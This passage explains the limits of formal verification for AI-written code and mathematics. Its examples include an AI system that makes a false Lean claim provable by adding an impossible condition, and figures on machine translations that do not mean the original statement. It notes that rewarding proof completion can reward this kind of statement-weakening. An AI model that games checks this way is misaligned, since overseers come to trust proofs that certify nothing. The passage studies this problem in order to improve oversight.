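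The guarantee holds for a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V processor, the Linux operating system and a fixed amount of memory. It doesn't rule out other kinds of bugs. The function that was supposed to open files only in "/safedir" could pass such a proof, because opening a file in "/safedir_private" isn't a crash.

Someone would have to specify that the function never opens a file outside the directory. If they define "inside" as having a path that begins with "/safedir", the insecure function meets the specification and the proof succeeds. The person has made the same mistake as the generator, and the proof checker can't detect it.

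*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives a mathematical example. Researchers asked an AI system to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The system added the condition that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

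Rewarding a model for completing proofs can also reward it for weakening the statement in this way. Mismatches are common even without such a reward. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which 89.5% of an AI agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics were valid Lean, but only 60.5% meant the same as the original. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that, of 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI released with its mathematics papers in October, about 38 didn't state the theorem claimed in the paper.

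A proof can also be about the wrong program. When researchers asked Claude to write a formal description of Etcd, a widely used database, it wrote something close to the textbook version of the algorithm Etcd is based on. The description passed every automatic check but reflected little of Etcd's actual code. Anthropic's proofs reduce this risk because they are about the compiled programs, not an AI system's description of them, but they still depend on models of the processor and operating system.

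With formal verification, people therefore judge the statement instead of the proof. The statement is usually far shorter, but it can still be hard to judge. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications that language models had written. A critic could be especially useful here, because it can often show what is wrong with a specification by giving one example, such as a file in "/safedir_private" that the definition would allow.
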